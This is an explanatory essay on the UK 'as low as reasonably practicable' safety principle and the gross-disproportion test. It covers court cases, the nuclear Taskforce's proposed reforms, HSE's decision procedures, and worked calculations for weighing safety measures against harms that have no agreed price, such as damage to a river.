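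The paragraphs that Lord Dyson did adopt may be a greater threat to the test. In them Lord Mance said that the criteria for reasonable practicability must "very largely reflect" those for the ordinary duty of care in negligence. That duty requires an employer to balance the risk against the expense and inconvenience of precautions, with no stated requirement of gross disproportion. Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* summarises the majority's view as being that the Factories Act duty was no stricter than the common law, and differed only in putting the burden of proof on the employer and in carrying possible criminal liability. These paragraphs are not binding on reasonable practicability either, but three of the five judges supported them.

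Lord Mance also relied on *Marshall v Gotham*, a 1954 decision of the House of Lords, then the highest court. Its facts were very like those of Edwards. A mine roof fell and killed a worker because of slickenside, a geological condition that nobody could have detected beforehand, and the owner could have propped every roof. This time the owner won. Lord Reid said the owner must take a practicable precaution "unless in the whole circumstances that would be unreasonable". He noted that the danger was very rare and the props would have been expensive, though not prohibitively so. They would also have given incomplete protection and a false sense of security.

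Lord Keith went further in the same case and was not prepared to accept that an employer's liability could depend solely on the proportion between the risk and the sacrifice needed to meet it. That counts against any single-ratio test, whether the required ratio is 10 or 1.

*Baker v Quantum* would have been a poor case for settling the size of the factor anyway. The trial judge found no evidence that hearing protection had ever been so costly or difficult that a reasonable employer could refuse it on those grounds. Nobody had challenged that finding, and Lord Kerr emphasised it in his dissent. A measure as cheap as ear protectors might well have been justified even at a factor of 1, and the judges were arguing about whether an employer could rely on an official limit.

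### A proposal to drop "gross"

The Taskforce concluded that the case law was inconsistent and that the government should clarify it. It recommended secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an existing Act, to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is "proportionate". Six matters would determine this:

- the nature of the hazard;
- its likelihood;
- the degree of possible harm and the number of people affected;
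- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure;
- any relevant policy guidance from a minister or regulator;
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

Nail says that this test is "substantively identical" to one that Burges Salmon had proposed to the Taskforce.

The Taskforce attached no ratio to the proposed test, so it is not the economists' factor of 1. The test also changes what can count against a measure. HSE's method considers only the duty-holder's own costs, but the last item on the list would let a duty-holder argue that society would lose something valuable. An economist might welcome that, but such an argument would be hard to put into figures and easy to exaggerate.

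The Taskforce's evidence gives only limited support to the change. In one of its examples, the designers of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor added expensive air filters while British regulators were assessing the design. By the Taskforce's account, the filters reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the yearly limit for members of the public, 1 millisievert (mSv), the reduction was 0.0001 mSv a year. Under the standard model of radiation risk, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose however small the dose, the chance of a fatal cancer is 0.005% per mSv. The filters would then lower each exposed person's yearly risk by 1 in 200 million. At HSE's current value for a fatal injury, that is worth about a penny per person, or £1,100 a year for 100,000 people. A disproportion factor of 10 would raise the spending ceiling to £11,000 a year. If the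 filters were as expensive as the Taskforce implies, the designers could probably have refused them under the existing test.

Another example concerns how high the same reactor's equipment could safely lift its spent fuel. An inspector suggested alternatives to the proposed design, including a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. The Taskforce itself calls these alternatives "grossly disproportionate", and the regulator eventually accepted the original design after much delay and expense. While the gross-disproportion test was in force, the Atomic Weapons Establishment also saved about £94 million and nine months on one programme by arguing successfully for proportionate earthquake protection.

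In all three examples, the duty-holder's willingness to argue and the regulator's willingness to listen seem to have mattered more than the word "gross". The Taskforce blames a culture of risk aversion for much of the problem. It also found that most duty-holders support their ALARP decisions with qualitative arguments and rarely use cost-benefit analysis. Changing the disproportion factor cannot directly alter a decision made without calculating a ratio, though it would matter more if the industry followed the Taskforce's advice to calculate more often.

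The factor is also already low for the smallest risks, where the Taskforce thinks overspending is worst. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, marks the upper end of its risk scale with "Basic Safety Levels" and the lower end with "Basic Safety Objectives". According to the Taskforce, the industry in practice uses a factor of 10 at the upper marker and 1 at the lower. Removing "gross" would therefore change little for the smallest risks. The effect would be greatest near the upper marker, where a measure costing five times its benefit is now compulsory and might become optional, so any loss of protection would fall on the people at the highest risk.

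The Taskforce also argued that Britain is an outlier, because other countries do not use the concept of gross disproportion. International radiation standards require doses to be "as low as reasonably achievable", taking economic and societal factors into account, and ONR considers this broadly equivalent to ALARP. A US executive order on reforming the country's nuclear regulator signalled an intention to abandon both that principle and the standard model of radiation risk, and a US proposal of July 2026 would drop "as low as reasonably achievable" from radiation rules. This is more radical than the Taskforce's approach, which would still require operators to take proportionate measures when doses are already below the legal limits. An operator with only fixed limits to meet could stop once it had met them.

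### What the government promised instead

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation*, published on 13 March 2026, responded to the Taskforce's 47 recommendations. Ministers had accepted all of them in principle, but Minhinick, in a lawyer's commentary also titled *Building our nuclear nation*, pointed out that the government would not carry out every one exactly as proposed. For example, the Taskforce wanted to replace the gross-disproportion test, but the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation so that employers in the nuclear industry could more easily tell what it means in practice.

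The government also promised that any change would maintain the level of protection for workers and the public. That promise would be hard to keep with a looser test. If the definition lowers the factor for some risks, duty-holders could refuse measures that the law now requires, and the people those measures would have protected would face more risk. The government could still keep its promise if the definition followed existing practice or mainly discouraged precautions that the law had never required. The definition will need careful drafting, because the government's summary of the case law accidentally reverses the test by describing the benefit, rather than the cost, as grossly disproportionate.

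Ministers were similarly cautious about the lower end of the risk scale. The Taskforce had asked them to direct regulators to treat any broadly acceptable risk as ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. They chose instead to appoint an independent panel of experts, which would define the terms of the tolerability framework for the nuclear industry and report by June 2026. The panel was not to revise the framework itself, the legal dose limits or the standard model of radiation risk. In *What proposed reforms could mean for new nuclear in the UK*, however, the law firm White & Case calls an update to the framework "long overdue", on the grounds that HSE based it on large power stations and newer designs have different risks.

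The timetable soon slipped. ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings on 27 July, when it opened a consultation on its revised Safety Assessment Principles, which guide its inspectors when they judge a nuclear operator's safety case. The government had also promised to consult on the definition of "grossly disproportionate" by summer 2026 and to finalise any changes by the end of the year. A detailed review of the reforms by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), appeared on 28 July and mentions neither a consultation on the definition nor a draft of it. The King's Speech in May had announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill with very little detail, and the review suggests that the bill might have to provide the legal power for the new definition.

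ONR's own proposals could have more practical effect than the definition. In its consultation, ONR (2026) proposed to rename the Basic Safety Objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels", to make clear that they are not targets for duty-holders. Once an operator meets them, inspectors should not seek further safety improvements. The annual dose level for normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv for people outside a nuclear site, and from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv for site employees who do not work directly with radiation.

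The old figure of 0.02 mSv came from HSE's boundary for broadly acceptable risk, since on the standard model that dose carries a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a fatal cancer. The new figure of 0.1 mSv carries a chance of 5 in 1,000,000 on the same model, so inspectors would stop asking for improvements at five times the risk that HSE treats as broadly acceptable for other industries. ONR defends the new figure by citing likely doses around nuclear sites, how accurately operators can measure them, and the existing radiation regulations. It does not claim that radiation is less dangerous than previously thought. Even the new level is a small fraction of the 2.7 mSv that the average person in Britain receives each year, mostly from natural background radiation and medical procedures.

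The operator's legal duty would continue below that level, because inspectors' guidance cannot change the statute. But an operator that knows the inspector will not ask about further measures has much less reason to look for them. ONR's consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and the regulator planned to publish the final principles by the end of the year.

The nuclear industry was enthusiastic about the government's programme. Tom Greatrex, chief executive of the Nuclear Industry Association, called it the most important thing Britain could do to cut the time and cost of building nuclear power stations. Lawyers were more divided. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) accepted that the existing system causes uncertainty and expense, but warned against treating caution as mere inefficiency. If regulators come to see their past caution as excessive, they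 will start from a lower standard when they decide what is proportionate, even if the legal test stays the same.

Nail expects the Taskforce's version to have important effects well beyond nuclear power, and the 39 Essex Chambers article on the bill says that it could affect the test in every high-hazard industry the 1974 Act governs. The government could avoid this by confining its own definition to the nuclear industry. Nuclear operators would then have a statutory definition of gross disproportion, while owners of chemical works, under the same general duty, would still have to rely on HSE's guidance and a few sentences from a 1949 judgment.

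## How does HSE decide when a calculation cannot settle the matter?

Most ALARP decisions involve no monetary calculation. HSE tells its inspectors that probably most of its judgements compare what a duty-holder does, or plans to do, with relevant good practice, and that everyday hazards rarely need an explicit evaluation of risk. According to HSE's index page *Expert guidance on risk management*, its guidance on ALARP demonstrations is for unusual work with no established good practice, and for places where a disaster is possible, such as petrochemical and nuclear sites. Even at those sites, calculation is the last step in the inspectors' procedure.

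HSE is revising much of this guidance. In a notice to inspectors, HSE (2025) said that it was reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines but did not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework. It has also withdrawn two papers in which its Hazardous Installations Directorate explained how to make ALARP decisions at major-hazard sites. The legal duty has not changed, and HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* still lists a manual for assessing the safety reports that the largest chemical sites must submit. The withdrawn papers remain useful because they explain, in more detail than the general guidelines, what inspectors did when a calculation could not settle the matter.

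### Calculation comes last

The directorate's procedure had four steps:

1. The duty-holder adopts relevant good practice.
2. If good practice is missing or does not reduce the risk far enough, the duty-holder lists further measures.
3. The duty-holder adopts the measures that look reasonable on their face, judged as engineering.
4. If the duty-holder objects to the cost of one of these measures, it must show that the cost is grossly disproportionate, which may require a calculation.

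HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, one of the withdrawn papers, covers sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH). It sets two questions for the site operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator answers the first with a list of measures and can answer the second in words or figures, depending on how high the risk is.

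Suppose an operator stores petrol in a tank with the overfill alarm that the industry standard requires, and an engineer suggests adding a valve that shuts off the flow automatically. If the valve looks sensible and nobody disputes its price, the operator fits it and does not need to estimate how often the tank would overflow or how many people an explosion would kill.

Under HSE's procedure, a measure that looks reasonable stays on the list until the operator shows that it costs too much, so missing figures tend to count in its favour. If every measure had to pass a calculation first, one whose benefit nobody could estimate might never be adopted.

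The procedure is weakest at the second step, because a measure that nobody thinks of never gets listed. HSE told the directorate's inspectors that if neither they nor the operator could identify a further measure that looked reasonable, the risk was ALARP. A cursory search could therefore end the assessment too early. To guard against this, the directorate assigned the search to a whole team of inspectors and required face-to-face discussions with the operator wherever an accident could plausibly kill many people. HSE also commissioned a database of risk-reduction measures for inspectors to consult. It expected only a minority of operators to have nothing left to try short of closing the plant.

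### How a measure becomes good practice

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) distinguishes good practice, which satisfies the law, from "best practice", which usually means something above the legal minimum.

Good practice can come from HSE's own guidance, other government departments, standards organisations or trade federations. HSE can also recognise an unwritten practice if it is well defined and established in the industry. Approved Codes of Practice have a special legal status. If a prosecutor proves that a duty-holder did not follow the relevant part of a code, the court will find the duty-holder at fault unless the duty-holder can show that they complied with the law in some other way.

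Before HSE recognises a practice, it must be satisfied that the practice takes account of the risks, the costs and benefits, and technical feasibility. The practice should remove the hazard or control it at source with physical engineering, and rely as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment. It must also be clear which situations the practice covers. In effect, HSE weighs cost against risk once for everyone with the same hazard, so a duty-holder who follows the practice does not normally have to repeat the comparison.

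A practice that is merely common has not been through this scrutiny. A whole industry may do something because it is cheap or customary, and HSE warns duty-holders not to assume that a universal practice is good enough. In Edwards, the National Coal Board's officials had never considered whether it was reasonably practicable to support the roadway, so another mine owner who copied them would have adopted a practice they had not assessed.

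Recognised good practice can also be sound but too narrow. HSE said that most guidance for onshore industries did not deal adequately with risks to the public. A chemical works next to a housing estate might therefore follow every relevant standard and still have to look for further measures.

Good practice also goes out of date as technology improves, prices fall and researchers learn more about a hazard. On 11 May 2026, HSE told firms not to cut engineered stone dry, because the dust can cause silicosis, a deadly lung disease. A week later, HSE's *Asbestos control limit review published* (2026) announced that the legal limit for asbestos would stay at 0.1 fibres per millilitre of air, averaged over four hours, although the European Union had lowered its own. HSE found no clear evidence that a lower limit would reduce exposure. It said that the law already requires employers to reduce exposure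 to as low as reasonably practicable, and that most asbestos work is designed to stay well below the limit. It also said that a lower limit would impose significant costs on businesses, but the announcement gives no figures for those costs or for the health benefits. HSE's argument depends on employers following the rules, and HSE itself said that training and enforcement affect exposure more than the limit does.

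When a standard becomes stricter, the owner of an existing plant has to check whether the plant can meet it. HSE accepts that it may not be reasonably practicable to fit everything a new plant would need. Installing a measure in a working plant can be expensive and dangerous, and an old plant may have few years left to benefit from it. The owner should then look for a partial solution. A duty-holder may also control the risk in a different way, provided the risk is no greater than under good practice.

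### The fair at Pinner

*Reducing risks, protecting people* describes a real decision made without using monetary values. Pinner, on the north-west outskirts of London, has held an annual street fair under a royal charter since 1337. By the 1990s the fair attracted about 50,000 people, and the rides had grown larger and more complicated while the streets had stayed the same size.

HSE studied the fair in 1993 by watching people set it up, run it and take it down, and by examining how the organisers managed safety. It identified hazards that included overcrowding and the dismantling of rides while crowds were still in the street. It compared what it saw with codes of practice and good practice at similar events, and considered the views of residents, the local authority and the police. It then ranked the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high" to decide which improvements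 should come first.

The study showed that simple changes to the fair's organisation and layout could eliminate some hazards and substantially reduce others. HSE discussed the findings with the local authority, the emergency services and the Showmen's Guild of Great Britain, and these bodies chose a series of measures. When HSE returned in 1994, it found significant improvements.

HSE's account gives no probability of a crush, no value for the injuries prevented and no disproportion factor. None was needed, because the changes were simple and the people who had to make them agreed. The case would have been harder if the only effective measure had been to move the fair out of the town centre. Organisers can use a five-point scale to decide which risk to deal with first, but not how much disruption a "high" risk justifies.

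### What a cost-benefit analysis may not do

HSE says that a duty-holder cannot use a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for an ALARP decision. The analysis relies on estimates of how often accidents happen and how many people they hurt, and HSE warns that decisions based on numerical estimates of risk alone may not be safe enough. Duty-holders should combine the figures with engineering analysis and experience of operating the plant.

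A firm also cannot use an analysis to undermine established standards and good practice. A factory owner, for example, cannot use figures to argue that the standard guard on a machine is not worth its price. If that were allowed, every firm could reopen the comparison that HSE had already made for the whole industry, using its own estimates and with a financial interest in the result. When a standard has become stricter, however, the owner of an existing plant can legitimately cite the cost of upgrading that particular plant.

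A statutory duty may also not allow cost to be considered. HSE distinguishes absolute duties from duties to do what is "practicable" and duties to do what is "reasonably practicable", and the gross-disproportion test applies to the last of these. HSE notes that some regulations set a different standard because they implement a European directive or another international measure. Where the law simply requires a measure, a duty-holder cannot defend leaving it out by showing that it costs 50 times its benefit.

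Finally, no calculation can justify an intolerable risk. HSE says that cost-benefit analysis and the gross-disproportion test do not apply to risks above its upper limits, and that the operator must reduce such risks almost irrespective of cost.

### The precautionary rule

When too little is known for a useful calculation, HSE distinguishes between uncertainty and ignorance. Under uncertainty, people know what might cause the harm but cannot say precisely how likely or how bad it would be. For example, they may have little data, or they may doubt their model of how a crack grows in a pressure vessel. Under ignorance, they are unaware that something matters.

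The Hazardous Installations Directorate had a precautionary rule for uncertainty. HSE told inspectors to invoke it when two conditions were both met:

- There is good reason to believe that serious harm to many people might occur, even if the chance is remote.
- Knowledge is too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a particular measure with confidence.

"Good reason" means empirical evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis. Someone can provide it by showing that an activity resembles others known to be dangerous, or by giving a sound theoretical explanation of how it would cause harm, which other experts may need to review. Merely imagining a disaster is not enough. The rule therefore cannot help with ignorance, where nobody has noticed the hazard. HSE addresses ignorance by consulting people from many disciplines and being open about its reasoning, so that others can point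 out what it has missed.

The £200,000 measure at the chemical plant illustrates the condition about uncertainty. Its ratio is about 21.5, which is above the factor of 10. But if the explosion could be ten times as likely as the engineers estimate, the true ratio could be as low as about 2.2, so the company cannot confidently reject the measure. A £5 million measure would have a ratio of about 540, or 54 if the explosion were ten times as likely, so the calculation is enough to reject it despite the uncertainty.

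If both conditions hold, the duty-holder should adopt the measures that look reasonable on their face. The duty-holder does not have to stop the activity or take every conceivable precaution. HSE does consider banning activities whose benefits cannot justify their risks, but that is a separate decision.

The decision then depends largely on what looks reasonable. An engineer can judge whether the £200,000 measure would work, whether similar plants use it and whether it would create new dangers. But if the calculation cannot show whether £200,000 is too much, the engineer may not be able to tell from experience either. The directorate required its inspectors to make these judgements as a team. That protects operators from one inspector's eccentric view, but a team may know no more than its members about how likely the plant is to explode.

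HSE can also handle uncertainty by replacing missing knowledge with a cautious assumption. For example, it may assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it, and control it very strictly. More generally, it constructs a credible scenario for how a hazard could lead to harm, which can be anything from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one. The assessor can then carry out an ordinary risk assessment, but the result depends on which scenario they choose.

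The exposure limits that HSE described in 2001 were set using both science and a judgement about cost. If a substance had a level of exposure that carried minimal risk, a scientific working group recommended that level as the limit. For many carcinogens no such level could be identified, so a committee that included employers and employees considered what firms could achieve through good workplace hygiene, taking social and economic factors into account. The committee could agree on a limit without first agreeing on how many cancers it would prevent.

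Where an accident could be catastrophic, HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments about how unlikely a failure is. It said it would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, in which, under certain conditions, cooling water that turns to steam can speed up the nuclear reaction, producing more heat and more steam. HSE objects to the design itself, so an operator could not answer the objection by calculating that those conditions would be rare.

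HSE also acknowledges that precautionary regulation "carries heavy penalties" when the concerns behind it prove to be passing. It does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as proof of safety, but it accepts that repeated, thorough searches that find nothing may indicate that the risk is small or absent.

### Many deaths and lost confidence

HSE uses "societal risk" to mean the chance that one accident will kill many people. "Societal concern" is broader and includes the public reaction. Accidents with many deaths can cause it, and so can dangers to children or risks that people particularly dread. HSE describes the resulting harm as a loss of confidence in the arrangements for protecting people, and of trust in the regulator and the duty-holder, and there is no agreed price for that lost trust.

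HSE divides responsibility for societal concerns between duty-holders and itself. A duty-holder must always consider the possibility of many deaths when judging gross disproportion. It must consider other societal concerns only where regulations, an approved code or HSE guidance tell it to. HSE takes the rest into account when it proposes regulations, recognises good practice or decides what to enforce. This division is sensible because a company has no reliable way to measure public trust, and its legal duty should not change with press coverage. The drawback is that a new concern may have no effect on the company's decision until HSE acts.

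The directorate's two papers treated societal risk slightly differently. HSE told inspectors to consider the risk to individuals and the risk of many deaths separately, and to require a measure if either made it reasonably practicable. But HSE also said that its policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based". Such a risk might exist at a plant where no single neighbour was in much danger but one accident could kill hundreds. HSE asked operators of these plants to adopt cheap measures voluntarily and to consider safer processes when the plant reached the end of its life.

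After research cast doubt on a formula that gave extra weight to large accidents, HSE also told inspectors to prefer "potential loss of life", the average number of deaths a year. An accident that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years and one that kills a single person once in 100 years both score 0.01. If HSE still wants more spent on preventing the larger accident, it has to use the disproportion factor or judgement. The directorate allowed a higher factor near schools and hospitals, partly because children and patients are harder to evacuate and may be more vulnerable to the hazard.

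### Risks moved from one group to another

A safety measure can protect one group by endangering another. HSE subtracts the added risk from the measure's benefit when the hazard is the same, as when a workshop blows its fumes into the street, and deals with the added risk separately when the hazard is different.

HSE gives the example of a chemical site that replaces its large storage tank with drums. A leak from a drum releases less than a leak from a tank, so people outside the site are safer. But workers face more risk because they have to change the drums over. The operator must take this added risk into account, though only as far as it controls that risk.

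If both risks are of death, the operator can compare them without a price by counting the deaths each option would cause on average. The comparison is harder if the drums would cause frequent minor injuries while the tank would have a tiny chance of poisoning a neighbourhood, because the operator then needs some way to weigh injuries against deaths.

Considering only the risks under the operator's control can also miss risks that the operator's decision creates elsewhere. If a firm gives up one solvent, its customers may switch to a more dangerous one that the firm neither makes nor handles. When HSE makes rules for a whole industry, it checks whether each option would reduce one risk but increase others. HSE gives the example of banning a solvent when the substitute is more hazardous.

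Some measures that protect people harm the environment. Water sprayed on a burning warehouse may save the people nearby but also wash chemicals into a river. The directorate's inspectors considered only risks to people, although HSE told them to remember that such conflicts could arise. At major chemical sites, the environment agencies share responsibility with HSE and need a way to judge how bad the damage to the river would be.

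### Environmental damage at major chemical sites

The standard method comes from *Environmental Risk Tolerability for COMAH Establishments*, a guideline from the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum (CDOIF), in which companies, trade unions and regulators work together. The guideline is not compulsory, but *Addressing the Challenges of Applying the CDOIF Guideline for Environmental Risk Tolerability* (Nicholls and Ritchie, 2018) reports that it had become the regulators' preferred guidance on environmental risk assessment.

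The forum grades harm by its extent, its severity and how long recovery would take. Harm counts as a major accident to the environment only if it exceeds the threshold on all three, so a severe but brief effect may not qualify. Other environmental laws may still apply to lesser harm. The thresholds depend on what is damaged. For fresh water and estuaries, damage reaches the required level in any of these cases:

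- The official chemical or ecological status of a river falls by one class over more than 2 kilometres.
- The damage covers at least 10% of a lake, pond, reservoir or estuary, or at least 2 hectares of it.
- People lose their drinking water for at least two hours, and the number of people multiplied by the number of hours exceeds 1,000.

A two-hour interruption therefore crosses the drinking-water threshold if it affects 600 people (1,200 person-hours) but not if it affects 400 (800 person-hours).

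These thresholds reflect expert opinion and some practical compromise. Under earlier government guidance, damage to a river counted if it affected 10 kilometres or 10% of the river's length, whichever was less. For a stream 5 kilometres long, the threshold was only 500 metres. The forum wanted to avoid such short distances and agreed on a fixed 2 kilometres, which is four times the old threshold for that stream.

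The forum sorts major accidents into four levels, A to D, and tolerates more severe accidents less often. To find the level, an operator works out the worst credible harm to each river, habitat or other feature, assuming that nothing limits the damage and the feature has to recover by itself. The level determines how frequent an accident must be to count as intolerable, tolerable if ALARP or broadly acceptable. The operator then adds up the frequencies of all the accidents on its site that could cause that level of harm to the same feature, taking account of the protection already in place. The limits apply to the whole site, so an operator with ten tanks cannot use the full allowance for each one.

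The operator has not weighed costs up to this point. If the remaining risk is in the middle region, the regulators require the operator to explain why reducing it further is not reasonably practicable. The explanation may include a cost-benefit analysis. The guideline covers the disproportion factor and how to include the cost of environmental harm and remediation. The COMAH Competent Authority, the joint body of regulators for these sites, developed its own guidance for environmental inspectors alongside the forum's.

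The grading can therefore show, without pricing the river, that an operator must consider doing more. Deciding whether a £500,000 wall to contain spills would cost too much takes more than the grading, because a level from A to D is not a sum of money. The clean-up cost puts a figure on part of the damage, but a river that takes ten years to recover by itself may cost very little to clean up.

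## What can the test decide when only some harms have a price?

The operator deciding whether to build the £500,000 spill wall may not need a price for the river. If the wall would also prevent enough deaths and injuries, that alone can justify building it. If not, the operator can calculate how much the river would have to be worth for the wall to pass the test, then judge whether it is worth that much. Both methods assume that the operator knows roughly how likely a spill is, and not knowing this causes different problems from lacking a price.

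### Missing prices and missing probabilities

Either can be missing without the other, as these examples show.

| | The harm has an agreed price | The harm has no agreed price |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability known well enough** | Deaths from falls on building sites | Damage to a river from a type of leak with a long record |
| **Probability unknown** | Deaths from a solvent that few people have used yet | Lost public trust after an accident of a kind that has never happened |

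A firm wants to know whether it must spend £200,000 on ventilation in case solvent vapour kills a worker. It can value the death at £2 million, but it has no data on the risk. At a disproportion factor of 10, the firm must install the ventilation if doing so reduces the chance of a death over the system's working life by at least 1 in 100, since a hundredth of £2 million, multiplied by 10, is £200,000. Toxicologists who cannot estimate the risk may still be able to say whether the reduction is likely to be larger or smaller than this break-even probability.

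With the river, the firm knows the probability of the harm but not its value, so it has to look for a break-even value instead. If it knows neither, it can only work out which combinations of probability and value would pass, and a less likely harm would have to be worse to pass.

Officials can create a price for a harm by agreeing on one. Death from cancer had no generally agreed value in 2001, but HSE's checklist, which uses 2003 prices, doubles the value of preventing a fatality when the death would be from cancer. HSE does not explain why it chose a factor of two, but inspectors can now include the dread of cancer in a calculation.

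Economists can also estimate a price where officials have not agreed on one. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending and regulation, describes several methods. One is to look at how much time and money people spend visiting a place with free admission. Another is to ask people what they would pay, although the Treasury warns that their answers are often biased or inconsistent.

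Some people object to any price, so a better survey would not satisfy them. Several conservation groups told the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce that protecting nature should come before cost, because nobody can put a price on species or habitats.

### The break-even value

Let C now stand for the cost of a measure after subtracting any savings, and split the benefit into P, the value of the priced harm it prevents, and U, the value of the unpriced harm. F is still the disproportion factor. P and U both allow for how likely the harm is. The duty-holder may refuse the measure only if

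**C > F × (P + U)**

U goes inside the brackets because HSE applies the factor to all benefits.

If C is no more than F × P, the duty-holder must adopt the measure, and nobody needs to put a price on U. This holds only if the measure does no unpriced harm of its own. If C is greater than F × P, the break-even value of U is

**C ÷ F − P**

HSE's chemical plant example illustrates both cases. Eliminating the risk of an explosion there is worth £9,283 in prevented casualties, at 2003 prices. With a factor of 10, the company must adopt any measure that eliminates the risk for up to about £93,000, whatever else the explosion might damage. If the measure costs £150,000, the prevented casualties alone are not enough to require it. The company must then adopt it only if the unpriced benefits are worth at least £150,000/10 − £9,283 = £5,717.

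Suppose the explosion would also destroy a nearby river, which counts because the plant is a major-hazard site whose regulations cover environmental damage. The chance of an explosion over the plant's lifetime is 1 in 4,000. The expected loss reaches £5,717 only if the river is worth 4,000 times as much, or about £23 million.

That answer depends heavily on the explosion's frequency and the disproportion factor. The table gives the smallest value of the river at which the £150,000 measure passes the test.

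| Yearly chance of an explosion | Factor of 1 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300,000 | £1,763 million | £563 million | £143 million |
| 1 in 100,000 (HSE's figure) | £563 million | £163 million | £23 million |
| 3 in 100,000 | £163 million | £30 million | No value needed |

The figures change so quickly because the casualties add a fixed £37 million to the harm. At a factor of 10 and HSE's frequency, an explosion has to cause £60 million of harm to justify the measure, so damage to the river has to make up the rest. If the explosion is a third as likely, the required harm rises to £180 million, and damage to the river has to cover the whole increase. If it is three times as likely, the required harm falls to £20 million, which the casualties exceed by themselves.

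The company would probably learn more from a better estimate of the explosion frequency than from a survey of what people would pay to protect the river. Even if there were no river, the measure would pass the test if the yearly chance of an explosion were at least 1 in 62,000, about 1.6 times HSE's figure. That is well within the threefold error HSE warns about, so the company would still struggle to justify refusing the measure unless it had already used cautious figures.

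When the frequency is reasonably certain, somebody has to judge whether the river is worth £23 million. That is easier than pricing it, because a rough lower or upper limit may be enough. If local people would clearly pay at least £40 million to keep the river, the measure passes, whatever the exact figure. It can also help to restate the £23 million as the value of preventing about 17 deaths, at HSE's 2003 prices, or as about £460 for each of 50,000 households. Some people will find it easier to say whether losing the river would be as bad as 17 deaths than to name a price for it. Others will find the comparison repellent, but the company still has to decide whether to adopt the measure.

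If nobody can tell whether the river is worth more or less than £23 million, the burden of proof matters. The 1974 Act places it on the employer, so a company whose case for refusal depends on the river being worth less than £23 million would presumably have to show that it is. But no court appears to have decided a case on such a calculation, and a judge might instead ask whether refusing was reasonable in all the circumstances, as Lord Reid did in *Marshall v Gotham*.

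One might also question whether the factor should apply to a river. The best argument for a factor above 1 was that strangers bear the risk while the company keeps the savings. That argument applies well enough to people who fish in the river or drink from it, but less obviously to the river's value for its own sake. If the factor applied only to the casualties, protecting the river would have to justify the remaining £57,000 without a multiplier, and the river would need to be worth about £229 million. HSE's rule that the factor applies to every benefit reduces that required value tenfold.

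### Measures that do unpriced harm

A measure can look cheap enough when only the priced harms are counted and still be a bad idea. Suppose the company could eliminate the explosion for £50,000, well below the £93,000 ceiling, but would have to drain a small wetland to do it. The company then needs to know how much harm to the wetland would change the decision.

The company can either subtract the harm from the benefit or add it to the cost. If it subtracts the harm, the measure fails once the wetland is worth more than £4,283, because each pound taken off the benefit lowers the cost ceiling by £10. If it adds the harm to the cost, the measure fails only once that value exceeds about £42,800. HSE's rules do not clearly favour either method. Its rule on transferred risk concerns people and its rule on costs concerns the duty-holder's own spending, so neither covers a wetland that belongs to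 nobody in particular.

The result of any test based on a ratio can depend on whether an effect is counted as a cost or a benefit. The UK government gives the example of carbon emissions. An analyst can treat higher emissions as a cost or lower emissions as a benefit, and the choice changes the ratio of benefits to costs but not the difference between them. This choice matters much more with a disproportion factor of 10 than with a factor of 1.

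### Does a high factor cover the harms left out?

A factor of 10 might seem to make all this unnecessary, because the company may have to spend ten times the value of the priced harms, and the extra money could serve as a rough allowance for the harms the calculation omits.

The gross-disproportion factor multiplies only the harms that have a price. If a leak would hurt nobody but would poison a river, and the damage to the river is unpriced, then preventing the leak has a priced benefit of zero. Ten times zero is still zero, so a company that relied on the factor to protect the river could refuse even a £100 valve that would stop the leak.

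When the accident would also hurt people, there is an allowance, but its size does not depend on the harm to the river. For HSE's explosion, raising the factor from 1 to 10 adds about £84,000 to the spending ceiling. At a plant where the explosion would cause a tenth of the casualties, it adds about £8,400, even if the river beside it is identical.

A high factor can still be a reasonable allowance for omitted harms that grow with the number of casualties. These include grief among relatives, if the price of a death leaves it out, and perhaps the strain on local hospitals. An analyst would do better to say which harms the factor is meant to cover, because otherwise someone may count them again.

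Public aversion to large accidents is the item most likely to be counted twice. HSE's factor of 10 for the chemical plant already allows for it. If HSE would have accepted a factor of 3 had the same people been at risk of dying separately, the increase from 3 to 10 adds about £65,000 to the ceiling, all of it for this aversion. If an analyst then adds £6,000 to U for the same aversion, the factor of 10 turns that into another £60,000, and the ceiling rises to about £153,000. An analyst who wants to include aversion in U should first reduce the factor to 3, which gives a ceiling of about £46,000. That is half the ceiling HSE reached by using the factor alone, so the two approaches put quite different values on the aversion.

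### Two options that leave different harms

HSE's rule is that a company should choose the option with the lowest residual risk among those that pass the test. This is easy to apply to explosions that only hurt people, but the rule can fail when there are two kinds of harm.

Suppose the chemical company has room for a blast wall or a containment building, but not both, and each costs £50,000. The wall would prevent most of the casualties but would not protect the river. The building would protect people less well but would keep nearly all the chemicals out of the river.

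| Option | Expected casualties remaining | Expected river damage remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Blast wall | 10% | 100% |
| Containment building | 40% | 10% |

Both options pass at a factor of 10 on casualties alone, with spending ceilings of about £84,000 for the wall and £56,000 for the building, so the test doesn't require a price for damage to the river at this stage. But neither option has the lowest residual risk, since the wall leaves fewer casualties and the building leaves less damage to the river. An option has the lowest residual risk only if it is at least as good as the others for every kind of harm.

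The company has to decide how much the river matters compared with the casualties. The wall prevents an extra £2,785 of expected casualties, while the building prevents an extra 90% of the expected damage to the river. These benefits are equal if the river is worth about £12.4 million, so the company should choose the building if it values the river above that figure and the wall if it values it below. The disproportion factor makes no difference because both options cost the same.

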